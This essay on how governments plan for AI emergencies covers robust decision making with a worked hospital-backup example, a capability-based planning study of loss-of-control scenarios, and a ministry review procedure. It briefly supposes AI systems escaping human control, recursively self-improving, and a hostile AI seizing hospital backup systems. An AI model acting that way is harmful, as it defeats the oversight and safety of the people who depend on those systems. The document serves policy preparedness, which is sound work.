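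In July 2025 the UK government (2025) announced a review of the NSRA's methods and a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. This shifts some attention from predicting emergencies to testing plans.

### Testing a plan against many futures

In 2003, RAND researchers set out a method called robust decision making, which starts from a plan rather than a choice of futures. Analysts test the plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They call this search scenario discovery because the scenarios come from the analysis. They then change the plan and test it again.

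A small version shows how this works. Suppose the ministry plans to wait for a clear sign of a takeoff and then install backup systems in hospitals, which takes 18 months. The unit doesn't know three things:

- how much warning it will get: 3, 6, 12, 24 or 36 months
- how long the hospitals' computers will then be down: three days, or one, two or four weeks
- whether suppliers will keep delivering

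These make 40 combinations. Hospitals can work on paper for three days. With backup systems, they can keep going for two weeks, or for one week if deliveries stop.

The plan fails in 24 of the 40 futures. In 18 of those 24, the warning is shorter than 18 months and the computers are down for at least a week. Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, the share of futures fitting the description that are failures. "Short warning, long outage" has a coverage of 75 percent and a density of 100 percent, so it is a very good summary of when the plan would fail.

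A fast takeoff might give only a short warning. The unit has therefore returned to the scenario it dropped, without first asking whether it could prevent a fast takeoff. If it installs the systems immediately instead, failures fall from 24 to 15. The remaining failures are all long outages, so reducing them would require a different improvement, such as larger stocks of medicine.

A team that began by looking for things it could influence, as the French school of scenario planning did, might have stopped much earlier. The ministry can't lengthen the warning, so the team would have had little reason to study short warnings. In robust decision making, analysts consider influence when they look for ways to improve the plan. If they find no improvements, the failures stay in the results.

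Planners who use this method still have to think about likelihood. The plan failed in 60 percent of the combinations, but that doesn't mean it has a 60 percent chance of failing, because the combinations may not be equally likely. Still, the unit often needs only a rough estimate. Suppose installing the systems now scores 2 points lower than waiting, and keeping the hospitals open adds 20 points. Installing now is better if there is more than a 10 percent chance of an outage in which it would make the difference. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 15 or 40 percent can still agree on the plan. If they disagree about whether it is 5 or 15 percent, they have to settle the argument or decide which mistake would be worse.

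Analysts can also miss a failure because they never varied its cause. In the example, the backup systems always work, so the unit would not discover what happens if a hostile AI system controls them too.

### Rating what a government can do

*Capability-Based Planning* applies similar principles to AI. Its five-person team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, the team picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. It sought varied scenarios rather than likely ones, and when several fitted the same combination, it chose the most severe.

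For loss of control, the three features are whether AI has recursively improved itself, whether it is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the harm is tangible. Half the combinations require recursive self-improvement, so omitting it would leave an obvious gap. Speed is not one of the features, so a set of scenarios built from them could still lack a fast takeoff.

Choosing the features in advance is meant to expose bias. The paper gives the example of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which used 15 planning scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

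The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, a rater asks whether the government would need the capability, whether it could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much harm it would cause.

In the loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no realistic substitute for any of them. The gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise in time was 62 percent for loss of control, compared with 36 percent for cyber threats.

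Suppose a response needs 12 independent capabilities and each has an 80 percent chance of working. All 12 will work only 7 percent of the time, a figure a planner could use to argue for preparing or for giving up. If each has a 90 percent chance, the figure rises to 28 percent, and at 95 percent it reaches 54 percent. Improving one capability helps little while the others are weak, but improving all of them helps a great deal. A ministry that judged each improvement separately could therefore reject them all and conclude that nothing would help.

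The pilot is too small to show that governments need 12 capabilities. The team rated only 13 of the 65, gave each at most two ratings and did the rating itself. The number of scenarios is also unclear, because four classes of eight make 32, but the paper counts 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team presents its results as an illustration of what the method could show with more experts.

In one of these illustrations, mobilising institutions helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4 percent of all scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32 percent. The team also found a short list of containment measures that only the scenarios threatening human existence required. A government could therefore set aside part of its budget for the worst cases, instead of choosing every measure by how many scenarios it helps in.

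The team itself filtered mildly for actionability. Where possible, it preferred threats and scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where to intervene. The grid for loss of control limits this effect by requiring some scenarios with intangible harms, but slow changes with no obvious starting point are still less likely to be selected.

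A locked-in race is one of these, and it could continue for years without any single event that calls for an emergency response. None of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in the team's "Winning the AGI Race" scenario. The team suggests that either its list has a gap or the problem is not one for emergency response. The second explanation seems more likely, since treaties and inspections take years to arrange. A planner who used only this method could prepare well for a takeoff and still neglect the race that led to it.

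### Forecasts tied to choices

A forecast can also fail to help officials because it doesn't show what their decisions would change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. The report recommends asking how the forecast would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements.

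This is good advice for prevention, but people planning to adapt often need only the probability of an event. A hospital deciding whether to buy generators needs to know that there is a 20 percent chance of a long power cut, even if no policy can change that. If forecasters studied only the effects of choices, they would tend to neglect events that no available choice affects, and so would be filtering for actionability themselves. The ministry could ask for both the chance of a fast takeoff by 2035 and how far that chance would fall if the United States and China agreed on inspections.

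Sarma and colleagues also warn against basing plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. That is true of backup power, but not of every measure. In the invented example with three plans, the plan that did best in a fast takeoff gained nothing under gradual progress.

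Third, they advise planners to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. The two they suggest are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume a long wait for AGI.

The first trigger may be very close. If leading models kept improving at the pace in the METR figures that the Government Office for Science cited, they could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 80 hours, or two working weeks, by around the end of October 2026. A ministry that adopted this trigger today might have to act on it immediately. The second trigger is harder to observe from outside, because AI companies hold most of the evidence and may not want to share it with competitors or regulators. Sarma and colleagues want the companies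 to develop standard ways of measuring it.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. This matters little for the advice about choices, since readers can judge the argument for themselves. It is more reason to be cautious about the claim that hard scenarios produce generally useful tools, because the only support for it in the summary is what "experience suggests".

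### A procedure for the ministry

The ministry's unit could have handled its fifth future in four steps that took little extra time. The times below are guesses for a six-person unit that wants to drop one future.

| Step | Working time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Record likelihood before discussing influence** | 1 hour | Officials may have to defend an alarming number in public |
| **Search for ways to adapt before dropping anything** | 12 hours | Hospitals and power companies have to lend staff, and the search may find nothing |
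| **List the dropped future with its warning signs** | 2 hours | Somebody has to watch for the signs |
| **Review the list twice a year** | 12 hours a year | False alarms take time away from other work |

The total for the first year is 27 hours, or about three and a half working days for one person. Each additional future the unit dropped would add about 14 hours, so a unit that wanted to drop ten would have to shorten the searches.

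First, each official spends ten minutes privately writing down a probability for every future. They do this before anyone can call a future hopeless, since that remark might influence the estimates. A range such as "10 to 40 percent" is fine, and much safer than a word, which can be misread. For example, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They meant that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. An official in a hurry could easily record that phrase as a low probability.

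In the second step, three people spend half a day working out what would happen to hospitals, electricity and food supplies if that future arrived. At least one should come from outside the unit, because a hospital manager will know about options that a technology official doesn't. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* recommends sorting ideas under five headings: mitigate, adapt, exploit, continue and terminate. It also advises teams to find ideas for every heading, which would stop the unit from considering only prevention. The group should include at least one measure it doubts will work, since planners can be wrong about what is futile.

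Half a day is a compromise, because a small unit can't carry out the full method in *Capability-Based Planning*. That method would require up to five judgements on each of 1,820 pairs (65 capabilities in 28 scenarios), divided among a large panel of experts. A small unit could still read through the list of capabilities for ideas.

The third step has a precedent in the NSRA. Under the older method, officials placed risks that fell short of the thresholds "under review" and marked them for later consideration. The ministry's entry might read:

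> We estimate a 10 to 40 percent chance of a fast takeoff by 2035. We have no detailed plan for it because we searched for half a day and found nothing affordable. We will reconsider if an AI company reports that AI has greatly sped up its research as a whole, or if the price of hospital backup systems falls by half.

This keeps the future's probability separate from the reason for dropping it. It also includes a sign that the ministry's influence has grown, which would not appear in a list of dangers alone.

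A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and some futures may give no usable sign. Uuk and colleagues caution that people might be unable to detect the most severe loss-of-control incidents, trace their cause or recover from them. Better monitoring would help with less severe ones. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND Europe advised the British government in 2025 to agree with AI developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. But planners shouldn't justify dropping a future by saying they will wait for a sign if that future may arrive without one.

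In the fourth step, the unit meets for an hour twice a year, and again whenever a sign appears. Members write new probabilities before looking at the old ones, then ask whether the reason for dropping each future still holds. Without fixed dates, a list can stay in use long after it stops making sense. *Capability-Based Planning* reports that the American planning scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, still shaped the national list of capabilities well after the threats had changed. Reviews can also become a formality, as some banks' annual stress tests did, so the unit could invite an outsider to choose one dropped future and argue for restoring it.

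If the search finds nothing the ministry can do, someone else may still be able to act. The unit can send the entry to the foreign ministry, the national power company or an ally with its own AI developers, and ask whether they have a plan. This takes only an email, and the replies would show whether each had been leaving the problem to the others.
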